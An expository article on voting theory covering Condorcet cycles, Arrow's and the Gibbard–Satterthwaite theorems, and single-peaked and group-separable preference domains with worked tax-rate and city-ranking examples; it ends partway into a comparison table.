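# Single-peaked and group-separable preferences in voting theory

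## Rankings, majority cycles and restricted domains

Voting theory studies rules that turn the preferences of many people into one decision. In the standard model, each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, and the rule returns a winner or a collective ranking. The candidates may be people, tax rates or thermostat settings. Majorities can contradict one another, and for some attractive rules nobody knows a fast way to compute the winner. Both problems are often less severe when the voters' rankings share a structure. In single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948, the candidates lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite. In group-separable preferences, which go back to work by Ken-ichi Inada in 1964, a binary tree splits the candidates into groups and each voter chooses an order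 at every split.

### Profiles and pairwise majorities

A profile lists every voter's ranking of the same candidates. Throughout, n is the number of voters and m is the number of candidates. Rankings are strict, meaning no voter ties two candidates, so there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings of m candidates, which is 6 for three candidates and 120 for five.

In the majority relation, candidate a beats candidate b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a, and the two tie if the numbers are equal. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, and a weak Condorcet winner beats or ties every other candidate. Both are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

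There may be no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Suppose voter 1 ranks a > b > c, voter 2 ranks b > c > a, and voter 3 ranks c > a > b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every alternative loses to another.

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 | a wins 2–1 |
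| b against c | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 | c wins 2–1 |

So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. This is a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter is consistent. Whichever candidate the group elects, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. A chair who controls the order of the votes can control the result. If a faces b first and the winner faces c, then c wins, but if b faces c first and the winner faces a, then a wins.

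A Condorcet winner can exist even when some candidates form a majority cycle. If all three voters rank a fourth candidate d above a, b and c, then d is a Condorcet winner, and the remaining cycle among a, b and c matters only when a full collective ranking is needed.

With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles, or about 5.6 per cent, contain a cycle. Six of these assign the rankings above to the voters in different orders, and the other six do the same with every ranking reversed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of voters and of candidates if all profiles are equally likely, but even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can lower it considerably. Real voters do not choose their rankings at random, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*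 (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites five studies published between 1970 and 1998 which suggest that cycles are rare in actual elections. They can still occur, however, and much of the theory concerns conditions that rule them out.

### Two impossibility theorems

Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing pairwise majority with another procedure also fails under conditions that look mild. With three or more candidates, no procedure for turning a profile into a collective ranking can meet all five of his conditions. The procedure must work for every possible profile. It must always return a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y. The collective order of x and y may depend only on how the voters order those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, a voter whose every strict preference automatically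 becomes the group's.

Pairwise majority voting meets all of these conditions except the requirement that the result be a ranking. Other procedures violate other conditions. With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. In the cyclic profile above, every candidate gets 3 points. Suppose voter 1 switches from a > b > c to b > a > c. No voter has changed their ranking of a and c, but a falls to 2 points while c keeps 3, so a and c are no longer tied and c ranks above a only because voter 1 moved b.

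A companion theorem concerns strategy-proof voting rules, under which no voter ever gains by reporting a false ranking. Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, is not strategy-proof. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > a > c and one ranks c > b > a, with ties going to the alphabetically earlier candidate. If everyone votes honestly, a wins. If the last voter instead reports b as their first choice, b beats a 4–3, and that voter prefers b to a.

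Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same independently in 1975. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states the theorem for rules that always name a single winner from three or more candidates and under which each candidate wins for at least one profile. If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The theorem fails with two candidates, because in a simple majority vote a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

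Both theorems assume that voters may hold any ranking. Arrow listed this among his conditions; in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is part of the definition of a voting rule, which must name a winner for every profile. Arrow's reason was that someone who designs a procedure before learning anything about the voters' preferences has to allow for every possible ranking. He also accepted that a procedure need not handle preferences the designer knows will never arise.

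### Restricting what voters may prefer

Arrow's other conditions can all be met if a voting rule does not have to accept every profile of rankings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), at least two of the three voters always have the same ranking. Pairwise majority voting returns that shared ranking, so there is never a cycle. There is also no dictator, provided the profiles vary enough for each voter to be outvoted sometimes.

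Some natural restrictions on preferences do not prevent majority cycles. For example, suppose three people are dividing six slices of pie, and each cares only about their own share. Division x gives them 3, 2 and 1 slices, y gives them 1, 3 and 2, and z gives them 2, 1 and 3. The first two people prefer x to z, the first and third prefer z to y, and the last two prefer y to x, so there is again a majority cycle. Restricting preferences may also fail to prevent strategic voting without a dictator. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, kept only the profiles in which no candidate is unanimously preferred to another, and found that a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners must still be a dictatorship.

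It therefore matters which rankings a restriction excludes, and much of the literature judges a restriction by its effect on the majority relation. Dasgupta and Maskin give a reason for this focus. They list six requirements for a voting rule, including equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of candidates, and strategy-proofness against both individuals and groups. They show that on any domain of preferences where some voting rule meets all six, majority rule is the only one that does.

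The word "domain" has two senses in this literature, and confusing them causes mistakes. Economists usually mean a set of permitted rankings, from which each voter independently picks one. Elkind and colleagues use the word more generally, for a set of profiles. The profiles in which two of three voters hold the same ranking form a domain only in this wider sense, because any voter may hold any ranking and only the combination of rankings is restricted.

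An axis is a left-to-right order of the candidates. With three candidates, a ranking is single-peaked on a given axis exactly when the middle candidate is not last. On the axis a, b, c, four of the six rankings are single-peaked, so three voters have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible single-peaked profiles. When the axis is fixed, whether one voter's ranking is single-peaked does not depend on the other voters' rankings.

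Whether a profile is single-peaked on some axis depends on all the voters' rankings together. Any of the three candidates may now take the middle position, as long as it is the same one for every voter, so a profile qualifies if at least one candidate is never ranked last. Of the 216 profiles, 168 qualify. No list of permitted rankings can describe these 168, because all six rankings appear among them and a list of all six would allow all 216 profiles. The cyclic profile is one of the 48 that fail. Each of its rankings is single-peaked on some axis, but c, a and b each come last once, so no axis works for all three voters. Group-separability also has two versions, one requiring a given tree and the other requiring only that some tree suit every voter.

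Whether the axis is fixed in advance matters for strategic voting. If it is fixed and public, a dishonest voter can choose only among rankings that fit it. If the rankings need only be single-peaked on some axis, a false ranking may change which axis fits, so anyone claiming that a rule is strategy-proof has to specify which false rankings voters can submit.

A domain of profiles is hereditary if every profile in it stays in the domain after any voters or candidates are deleted. The single-peaked domain is hereditary because the remaining rankings still fit the axis once the deleted candidates are removed from it. The domain of profiles with a weak Condorcet winner is not hereditary. Suppose two voters rank a > b > c, one ranks b > c > a and one ranks c > a > b. Candidate a beats b by 3–1 and ties with c, so a is a weak Condorcet winner. Removing one of the two identical voters leaves a three-voter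 cycle with no weak Condorcet winner. Hereditary domains are convenient because they can be described by a list of small forbidden patterns. For example, value restriction forbids this cycle anywhere in a profile.

### Distances and running times

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of exchanges of adjacent candidates needed to turn one into the other. It equals the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. The distance from a > b > c to b > c > a is 2, because a changes places with b and then with c. The Kemeny rule selects as the collective ranking the one with the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings. In the cyclic profile, a > b > c is at distance 0 from voter 1's ranking and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 4. The rankings of voters 2 and 3 also total 4, and the remaining three possible rankings total 5, so the three voters' rankings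 tie.

That calculation was short because there were only six rankings to try, but the work can grow quickly in larger elections. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. We can find a Condorcet winner in polynomial time by comparing all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, with one pass through the n rankings for each pair. For twenty candidates, this means comparing 190 pairs, while trying every possible collective ranking would mean going through about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings.

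There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Kemeny ranking, because the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. In an earlier, shorter overview, also called *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters count Plurality and Borda among the easy rules. They name the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules as three prominent rules with NP-hard winner problems. The Dodgson rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest adjacent swaps in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner, and the Young rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters deleted to become one.

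An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, and it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP remains open, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in November 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*. "NP-hard" also does not mean "needs exponential time", and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), further weakens the link between the two.

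Some NP-hard problems are manageable when one quantity is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a given parameter if, for each fixed value of that parameter, an algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the input size, with an exponent that does not depend on the parameter. Computing a Kemeny ranking is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates. With five candidates, there are 120 rankings to score however many people vote, and doubling the number of voters roughly doubles the work. Trying every committee of k members from m candidates does not meet the definition with k as the parameter, because the number of committees grows roughly like m^k, so the exponent increases with k.

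### Two separate benefits

Black and the economists after him restricted preferences to get a majority relation without cycles and voting rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Computer scientists became interested in these restrictions after Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that the winner of an election can be hard to compute. In 2007, Toby Walsh began to study whether the restrictions would also make the computation fast.

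Guaranteeing a Condorcet winner does not necessarily make voting rules easy to compute. Elkind and colleagues point out that the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner imposes so little order on the individual rankings that many important rules remain hard to compute there. If a profile is single-peaked, its majority relation has no strict cycle even if nobody knows the axis, but many of the fast algorithms work along the axis and cannot start until someone has found it.

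## Single-peaked preferences along an axis

In his 1948 paper, *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, Duncan Black studied what a committee would decide when its members compare motions in pairs, each voting according to a definite ranking of the motions. He was looking for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority" (quoted in Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*). This is a Condorcet winner, but Black worked out the idea without knowing of Condorcet. In the preface to *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (Black, 1987), he recalled that when he failed to get an earlier version published in 1947, he did not know the theory had a history.

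Black drew each member's preferences as a curve over the motions, with better-liked motions higher up. If some left-to-right order of the motions gives every member's curve a single peak, the committee's choice is the middle one of the members' favourites. He expected single-peaked curves in some practical problems, especially votes on a number, such as the legal school-leaving age.

Kenneth Arrow came to the subject from welfare economics and wanted a collective ranking as well as a winner. After proving his impossibility theorem, Arrow (1950) concluded that the condition to give up was that a rule must work for a wide range of individual rankings. His 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, examined single-peakedness as a restriction on those rankings that would avoid the impossibility. According to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019), Arrow thought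 of single-peakedness as a form of similarity between people, who judge the alternatives along a common dimension even if they rank them differently.

Elkind and colleagues credit Arrow with an independent discovery, but relations between Black and Arrow were poor. In *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, Igersheim (2025) uses archives to reconstruct a long dispute over priority, and finds that Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work until American researchers championed it from the 1960s onwards.

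### A ranking that fits and one that fails

Suppose a parliament has to choose an income tax rate from 10, 20, 40, 55 and 70 per cent. The natural axis is the numerical order. A member who ranks 20 > 10 > 40 > 55 > 70 has a single-peaked ranking on this axis, because each step away from 20, up or down, leads to a rate the member likes less.

Elkind and colleagues contrast this with a politician who likes 20 per cent best, 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third. With the other two rates included, the ranking might be 20 > 70 > 40 > 55 > 10. Going up from 20, the politician's preference falls at 40 but is higher again at 70, so the curve has a second peak and the ranking is not single-peaked on this axis.

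There are three common ways to state the condition. For a given axis and a ranking whose top candidate is p, they are:

- Decline on both sides: if y lies between p and x on the axis, then y ranks above x.
- No valley: there are no three candidates x, y and z, in that order along the axis, such that x and z both rank above y.
- Unbroken top sets: for every t, the top t candidates form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

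Black's definition is close to requiring that preference decline on both sides of the peak, and Arrow's essentially requires that there be no valleys. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, describes preferences as a curve whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. If a voter's favourite is at one end of the axis, the curve only falls or only rises, which also counts as single-peaked.

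A cycle of implications proves that the three conditions are equivalent. The proof starts with a ranking that declines on both sides of p, and any candidates x, y and z in that order along the axis. If y is p, no candidate ranks above it. Otherwise p is on one side of y, and y lies between p and whichever of x and z is on the other side. Then y ranks above that candidate, so there is no valley at y.

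Next, suppose a ranking's top t candidates do not form an unbroken stretch on the axis. Then some candidate y outside the top t lies between two members of the top t. Both rank above y, so the ranking has a valley.

Finally, suppose all the top sets are unbroken and y lies between p and x. The set consisting of x and everything ranked above it contains p and x, so it must also contain y. Since x is the lowest-ranked member of this set, y ranks above x. The ranking therefore declines on both sides of p, which completes the cycle of implications.

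The politician's ranking breaks all three conditions. The 40 per cent rate lies between the favourite, 20, and 70 but ranks below 70. The ranking also has a valley at 40, and its top two rates, 20 and 70, have a gap between them.

To check a ranking for valleys, it is enough to check each triple of consecutive candidates on the axis. If x, y, z is a valley, the lowest-ranked candidate in the stretch from x to z cannot be x or z, because y ranks below both. That candidate therefore has a neighbour on each side within the stretch, and both neighbours rank above it, so the three form a valley. For five tax rates, this means checking three triples instead of ten.

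### Reading rankings off an axis

If a ranking is single-peaked on an axis, its last-placed candidate must be at one end of the axis, since otherwise the candidates above it would not form an unbroken stretch. The second-last candidate must likewise be at one end of what remains once the last is removed, and so on up the ranking. A voter's ranking can therefore be described, from the bottom up, as a series of choices between the two ends of the remaining axis.

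On the tax axis, a voter might put 70 last, which leaves 10, 20, 40 and 55. The voter then chooses between the two ends, 10 and 55, and puts 10 second-last. From 20, 40 and 55 the voter drops 55, and from 20 and 40 the voter drops 40. The resulting ranking is 20 > 40 > 55 > 10 > 70. Each series of choices gives a different ranking, and every single-peaked ranking comes from such a series. With m candidates there are m − 1 two-way choices, so an axis admits 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings.

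| Candidates | All rankings, m! | Single-peaked on a given axis, 2^(m−1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

So the restriction is mild for three candidates and severe for ten. It also leaves some voters more freedom than others. A voter who likes 10 per cent best has only one possible ranking, because all the other rates lie on the same side. A voter who likes 20 best must rank 40, 55 and 70 in that order but can put 10 in any of four places. A voter who likes 40 best must rank 20 above 10 and 55 above 70, and there are six ways to merge the two pairs. A voter who likes 55 best has four possible rankings and one who likes 70 best has one, so the total is again 16.

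### Distances along the axis

A stricter model places each voter's ideal rate on the numerical scale and has the voter rank the five rates by their distance from it. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences Euclidean. All of them are single-peaked, but the converse is false. As a voter's ideal rate moves up the scale, the ranking changes only when the ideal passes the midpoint between two of the five rates. The rates form ten pairs with ten different midpoints, so the model allows 11 rankings.

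| Favourite rate | 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked rankings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Rankings by distance | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

One of the five missing rankings is 20 > 40 > 55 > 70 > 10. A voter who wants a low tax but thinks that 10 per cent would close the schools might well hold it. No ideal rate can produce this ranking by distance, because the ideal would have to be below 30 to be nearer to 20 than to 40, and above 40 to be nearer to 70 than to 10. The ranking is still single-peaked, because single-peakedness does not fix the order of two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite.

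The definition therefore does not require equal spacing or a preference that declines equally fast to the left and right of the peak. Replacing the rates with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or any other increasing numbers, would leave the same 16 rankings. The strength of a preference is also irrelevant. Vlek notes as one consequence of Black's analysis that the exact shape of the curves does not affect the result, and compares this with economics.

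Some applications assume symmetry. Jordi Massó and Inés Moreno de Barreda, cited by Barberà and colleagues, found in 2011 that such symmetry conditions make additional voting rules strategy-proof. General results about single-peaked preferences do not need this extra assumption.

### One axis for all the voters

Every ranking is single-peaked on some axis. For example, the politician's ranking, 20 > 70 > 40 > 55 > 10, fits the axis 10, 40, 20, 70, 55. One can build an axis for any ranking by starting with the top candidate and adding the others in order of preference, placing each at the left or right end. There are again m − 1 choices with two options each, so a ranking fits 2^(m−1) axes. These axes come in mirror-image pairs, since reversing an axis does not change which rankings are single-peaked on it.

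Each additional voter can only shorten the list of suitable axes. Two voters are enough to cut it to the minimum if one ranks the candidates a > b > c > d > e and the other ranks them in the opposite order. Of a, b and d, for example, the first voter ranks d last and the second ranks a last. No voter can rank the middle candidate of the three on the axis last among them, so the middle candidate must be b. The same argument fixes the middle candidate of every triple, which leaves only the axis a, b, c, d, e and its mirror image. Conversely, every axis admits one such pair of opposite rankings, which Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, obtains by reading the axis in each direction.

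Elkind and colleagues give an example with seven candidates in which the voters' compatibility depends on who is in the profile:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | b > a > c > d > e > f > g |
| 2 | d > e > f > c > b > g > a |
| 3 | c > e > d > b > f > a > g |

On the alphabetical axis, the rankings of voters 1 and 2 are single-peaked, but voter 3's ranking has a valley at d, between c and e. If d and e swap places, the rankings of voters 2 and 3 are both single-peaked. No axis makes the rankings of voters 1 and 3 both single-peaked. Among b, d and e, voter 1 ranks e last and voter 3 ranks b last, so d would have to lie between b and e. If c is on the same side of d as b, voter 3's ranking has a valley at d, because voter 3 ranks c and e above d. If c is on the same side as e, voter 1's ranking has a valley at d, because voter 1 ranks b and c above d.

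A quicker test can rule out some profiles by counting the candidates that voters rank last. If there are three or more, no axis fits, because each voter's last choice must be at one of the axis's two ends. Passing the test does not prove that a profile is single-peaked. Voters 1 and 3, for example, would pass because they both rank g last.

Many unrelated rankings are very unlikely to share an axis, so single-peaked profiles need some common cause. With five candidates there are 120 axes, or 60 if mirror images count once, and each fits a randomly chosen ranking with probability 16/120. If ten voters choose their rankings at random and independently, the probability that at least one axis fits all their rankings is at most 60 × (16/120)^10, which is less than one in nine million.

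It is often easy to imagine a common cause for single-peaked preferences. Barberà and colleagues mention people who want a public service close to where they live, voters who prefer candidates with views near their own, and the division of a resource between two uses. If a council splits a fixed budget between schools and roads, the possible shares for schools form an axis. People who prefer a balanced mixture to the extremes will tend to have one best share and like other shares less the further they are from it on either side.

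Preferences may not be single-peaked even when the options have an obvious axis. If a town is choosing where along a road to put a rubbish dump, residents may want it as far from home as possible. Someone who lives near the middle then likes the two ends best and the middle least, so their preference curve has a dip instead of a single peak. Preferences over candidates for office may also not be single-peaked, because voters may care about more than where a candidate stands between left and right. Vlek leaves open how well Black's assumption carries over from motions to candidates.

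### The median voter theorem

If an odd number of voters have rankings that are single-peaked on a common axis, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The median voter is the one in the middle when the voters are ordered by the position of their favourites on the axis, with ties broken arbitrarily.

To prove this, write n = 2k + 1 and let c be the median voter's favourite. Take any candidate x to the left of c. The median voter and the k voters further along the line have favourites at c or to its right. For each of them, c is either the favourite or between the favourite and x, so all k + 1 of them, a strict majority, prefer c to x. If x is to the right of c, the same argument applies to the median voter and the k voters earlier in the line.

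In the tax example, suppose five members of parliament have favourite rates of 10, 20, 20, 55 and 70 per cent. The third member's favourite is 20. A rate of 20 gets four votes against 10. Against 40 or 55, it wins 3–2 with the votes of the first three members. Against 70, it gets the same three votes and possibly a fourth from the member whose favourite is 55, who could rank 20 and 70 either way.

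The average of the five favourites is 35 per cent, well above the winning rate of 20. If the member who wants 55 switched to 70, the average would rise to 38 and the winner would still be 20. The outcome depends on how many voters are on each side, so a minority with extreme or intense preferences has no more influence than one with moderate preferences. For the same reason, the median serves as a starting point for strategy-proof rules. Hervé Moulin characterised a family of these rules in 1980.

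The theorem also saves work, because anyone who knows the axis needs to ask each voter only for a favourite and can skip the pairwise contests. Vlek suggests that Black cared about the theorem as a quick way to determine what a committee will adopt, whereas later readers value its guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. Black knew that the guarantee depended on the shape of the curves. He wrote that without single peaks there may be no motion that defeats all the others, and that this is "by no means exceptional".

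### From a winner to a full ranking

The majority relation is transitive if x beats z whenever x beats y and y beats z, and it then provides the collective ranking Arrow wanted. With an odd number of voters, it is transitive in every single-peaked profile.

Suppose instead that x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Then more than half of the n voters prefer x to y, more than half prefer y to z, and at least half prefer z to x. Any two of these groups share a voter, because their sizes add up to more than n. So some voter prefers x to y and y to z, and ranks z last of the three. Another prefers y to z and z to x, and ranks x last. A third prefers z to x and x to y, and ranks y last. Each candidate is therefore ranked last of the three by some voter. This is impossible because no voter ranks the candidate in the middle on the axis last of the three, so the supposition is false.

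With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so a transitive majority relation ranks all the candidates from first to last. Applying the median voter theorem repeatedly can produce this ranking. The Condorcet winner comes first. Deleting it leaves a single-peaked profile, whose Condorcet winner comes second, and so on.

In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters have single-peaked rankings on the axis a, b, c, d:

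- voter 1: a > b > c > d
- voter 2: b > c > d > a
- voter 3: c > b > a > d

The voters' favourites are a, b and c, so b is the median favourite and wins. Without b, the favourites are a, c and c, so c wins. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to d, so a beats d. The majority ranking is therefore b > c > a > d, which differs from all three voters' rankings.

The reason is that different voters hold the median position in different rounds. Voter 2 decides the first round but is outvoted in the last, where the other two prefer a to d. Voter 3 agrees with the majority on every comparison except b against c. The group therefore adopts the median voter's first choice, but not necessarily the rest of that voter's ranking.

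The voters' favourites alone do not determine the majority ranking below first place. If voter 2 changed from b > c > d > a to b > a > c > d, the three favourites would be the same and b would still win. But voters 1 and 2 would now prefer a to c, and the majority ranking would be b > a > c > d.

No voter holds the majority ranking b > c > a > d, but it is single-peaked on the voters' axis. When n is odd, the majority ranking is always single-peaked on that axis. Let w be the Condorcet winner, and suppose y lies between w and another candidate x. Because w is the median favourite, a strict majority of voters have their favourite at w or on the side of w away from x. For these voters, y lies between their favourite and x, so they prefer y to x. The majority ranking therefore declines on both sides of w.

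### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters there are two median voters, who may have different favourites. Vlek reports Black's conclusion that the committee may then be tied between these two favourites, and that a chair has to decide. Both favourites and every candidate between them on the axis are weak Condorcet winners. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the axis a, b, c, d, e and six voters, whose favourites are a, a, b, d, d and e. The median voters favour b and d, so the weak Condorcet winners are b, c and d. Candidate c is unbeaten although it is nobody's favourite, while a loses to b by 4–2 and e loses to d by 5–1.

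Ties cause a bigger problem for the collective ranking. Suppose two voters rank b > a > c and two rank c > b > a. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. All four voters prefer b to a, but c ties 2–2 with both a and b. No collective ranking fits these results, even one that allows ties, because placing c level with both a and b would also place a and b level with each other.

The proof of transitivity used an odd n only to exclude ties, so it still shows that strict majorities are transitive when n is even: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. Barberà and colleagues state the general result that the majority relation is transitive for an odd number of voters and "quasi-transitive", meaning that its strict part is transitive, for any number. There is still no majority cycle, and there is always a weak Condorcet winner, but an even number of voters may not produce the full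 ranking that Arrow demanded.

A chair can supply the missing ranking by breaking every tie according to one fixed order of the candidates, but that order must be single-peaked on the same axis. Breaking ties this way has the same effect as adding one more voter. With an even number of voters, the winner of a pairwise contest leads by at least two votes, so the extra ballot changes the result only when there is a tie. If the chair ranks c > b > a, the four voters above produce the collective ranking c > b > a. The ranking a > c > b has a valley at b, and a chair who uses it brings back the cycle, because b beats a on the voters' own ballots, while the chair's vote makes a beat c and c beat b.

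## Group-separable preferences along a binary tree

An axis suits options that differ in degree, such as tax rates, but other options fall into groups. A person choosing a city to visit may decide on a continent before comparing its cities, and two people who use the same groups can still have opposite preferences. Group-separable preferences describe this pattern and, like single-peaked preferences, rule out majority cycles.

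Arrow's 1951 book gave two conditions under which majority voting produces consistent results. Ken-ichi Inada, who was interested in majority cycles, added further sufficient conditions in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* (1964), and saw them as generalisations or modifications of Arrow's. Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) called one of them "Preferences separable into Two Groups". Inada's *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (1969) then aimed to catalogue every list of rankings from which voters can choose freely without ever producing an inconsistent majority.

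### Inada's definition

A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more candidates can be split into two nonempty groups such that each voter ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the other. The split must be the same for all voters, but they may disagree about which group is better.

A set of two candidates always splits into its two members, so *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) states the condition only for sets of three or more. A set of three can only split into one candidate and a pair. Each voter ranks the lone candidate above both of the others or below both, so that candidate never comes second. Weddepohl (1970), in *Vector representation of majority voting*, lists this as condition F of Inada's catalogue, which requires every voter to consider one particular alternative strictly best or strictly worst, unless the voter is indifferent among all three.

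It is tempting to think that checking every set of three is enough. According to Ballester and Haeringer (2010), in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, Inada announced in 1964 that the condition on triples was equivalent to group-separability, and corrected this in 1969. Two voters and four candidates are enough for a counterexample:

- voter 1: a > b > c > d
- voter 2: b > d > a > c

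With only two voters, at most two of any three candidates can rank second among the three, so every triple can be split. The full set cannot, because no split works for both voters. Voter 1 ranks one whole group above the other only if the split separates a from the rest, a and b from c and d, or d from the rest. Voter 2 does so only if it separates b from the rest, b and d from a and c, or c from the rest.

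Raynaud (1981), in *Paradoxical Results from Inada's Conditions for Majority Rule*, measured voters' freedom by the number of different rankings a condition allows. The two rankings above and their reverses satisfy the condition on triples, but adding any fifth ranking of the four candidates violates it. A group-separable profile can contain eight different rankings of four candidates. With m candidates, Raynaud found a maximum of 2^(m−1) different rankings for group-separable profiles and 2^(m−2) for the other profiles that satisfy the condition on triples.

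### From sets to a tree

Applying Inada's definition to six candidates means finding a split for each of the 57 subsets with two or more candidates. A binary tree needs only five splits. Its root divides the candidates into two groups, and each group with more than one member divides again until every candidate is alone at a leaf. A ranking is tree-consistent if, at every branching, it places all the candidates on one side above all those on the other. To produce such a ranking, a voter chooses which side comes first at each branching and reads off the leaves in order.

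Raynaud used an early version of this idea, which he called a "sequential bipartition". *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) credits the current tree definition to Alexander Karpov's 2019 work. *Explaining Preferences by Multiple Patterns in Voters' Behavior* (Kraiczy and Elkind, 2022) gives a full proof that a profile is group-separable exactly when all its rankings are consistent with one binary tree.

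For one direction, suppose that such a tree exists, and let S be any set of two or more candidates. If we go down from the root for as long as all of S lies on one side, we reach a branching with members of S on both sides. Every voter ranks all the candidates on one side of that branching above all those on the other, and therefore ranks the members of S in the same way. The branching thus splits S into the two groups that Inada's definition requires.

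For the other direction, suppose that every set of two or more candidates has a suitable split. The split of the full set gives the two sides of the root. Splitting each group that still has more than one member, until only single candidates remain, gives the rest of the tree. At every branching, each voter ranks one whole side above the other, so all the rankings are tree-consistent.

A binary tree on m candidates permits 2^(m−1) rankings, the same number as are single-peaked on an axis. Each branching splits one group into two, so separating all m candidates takes m − 1 branchings. The two groups at each branching can be ranked in either order, and different choices give different rankings because swapping the groups reverses the order of every pair of candidates that the branching separates.

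### Six cities and five questions

In an example from Elkind and colleagues, four voters rank Austin, Bergen, Calgary, Lisbon, Madrid and Nice. The tree has five branchings:

- The root separates North America from Europe.
- Within North America, a branching separates Austin from Calgary, or the United States from Canada.
- Within Europe, a branching separates Bergen in the north from the three southern cities.
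- Within southern Europe, a branching separates Nice from the Iberian Peninsula.
- Within the Iberian Peninsula, the last branching separates Madrid from Lisbon, or Spain from Portugal.

The five choices allow 2^5 = 32 of the 720 possible rankings of six cities. The table shows which side each voter puts first in each choice, and the resulting ranking by the cities' initials.

| Voter | Continent | North America | Europe | Southern Europe | Iberia | Ranking |
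|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North America | Austin | north | Nice | Madrid | A > C > B > N > M > L |
| 2 | Europe | Austin | south | Nice | Madrid | N > M > L > B > A > C |
| 3 | North America | Calgary | south | Nice | Madrid | C > A > N > M > L > B |
| 4 | Europe | Calgary | north | Iberia | Lisbon | B > L > M > N > C > A |

Voter 2, for example, prefers Europe, so the four European cities take the top four places. The voter also prefers the south, so Bergen comes fourth, and the remaining choices fix the order of the other cities. No axis makes all four voters' preferences single-peaked, because they rank four different cities last and only the cities at the two ends of an axis can be ranked last.

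Kraiczy and Elkind interpret each branching as a yes/no attribute. The candidates on one side have the attribute and those on the other lack it, and each voter finds it either desirable or undesirable. In this example, one attribute is being in Europe. Attributes lower in the tree apply to only some of the candidates. Whether a city is in Spain or Portugal, for instance, matters only when comparing cities on the Iberian Peninsula.

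Voters may disagree on every attribute, but they must agree on which attributes take priority. A ranking of Nice first, Austin second and Madrid third does not fit this tree, because a North American city comes between two European ones. A voter with this ranking might care more about a city's size or weather than its continent. Group-separability requires a shared way of sorting the candidates, just as single-peakedness requires a shared axis.

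A tree that fits the rankings may not be the one the voters have in mind. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank Nice, Madrid and Lisbon in that order, and voter 4 reverses it. A tree that first separates Lisbon from the other two, and then Nice from Madrid, would also fit all four voters. A clone decomposition tree, a more general diagram of the groups that all voters keep together, represents both possibilities. A fifth voter with the ranking N > L > M > B > C > A would rule out the alternative tree, because this voter puts Lisbon between Nice and Madrid.

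### An axis and a tree for three candidates

The difference between single-peaked and group-separable preferences is easiest to see with three candidates. If preferences are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, candidate b never comes last. In the tree ((a, b), c), each pair of brackets encloses the candidates below one branching. The root separates c from a and b, so c never comes second if preferences are group-separable along this tree. Each structure allows four of the six possible rankings, and three of these are allowed by both.

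| Ranking | Fits the axis a, b, c | Fits the tree ((a, b), c) |
|---|---|---|
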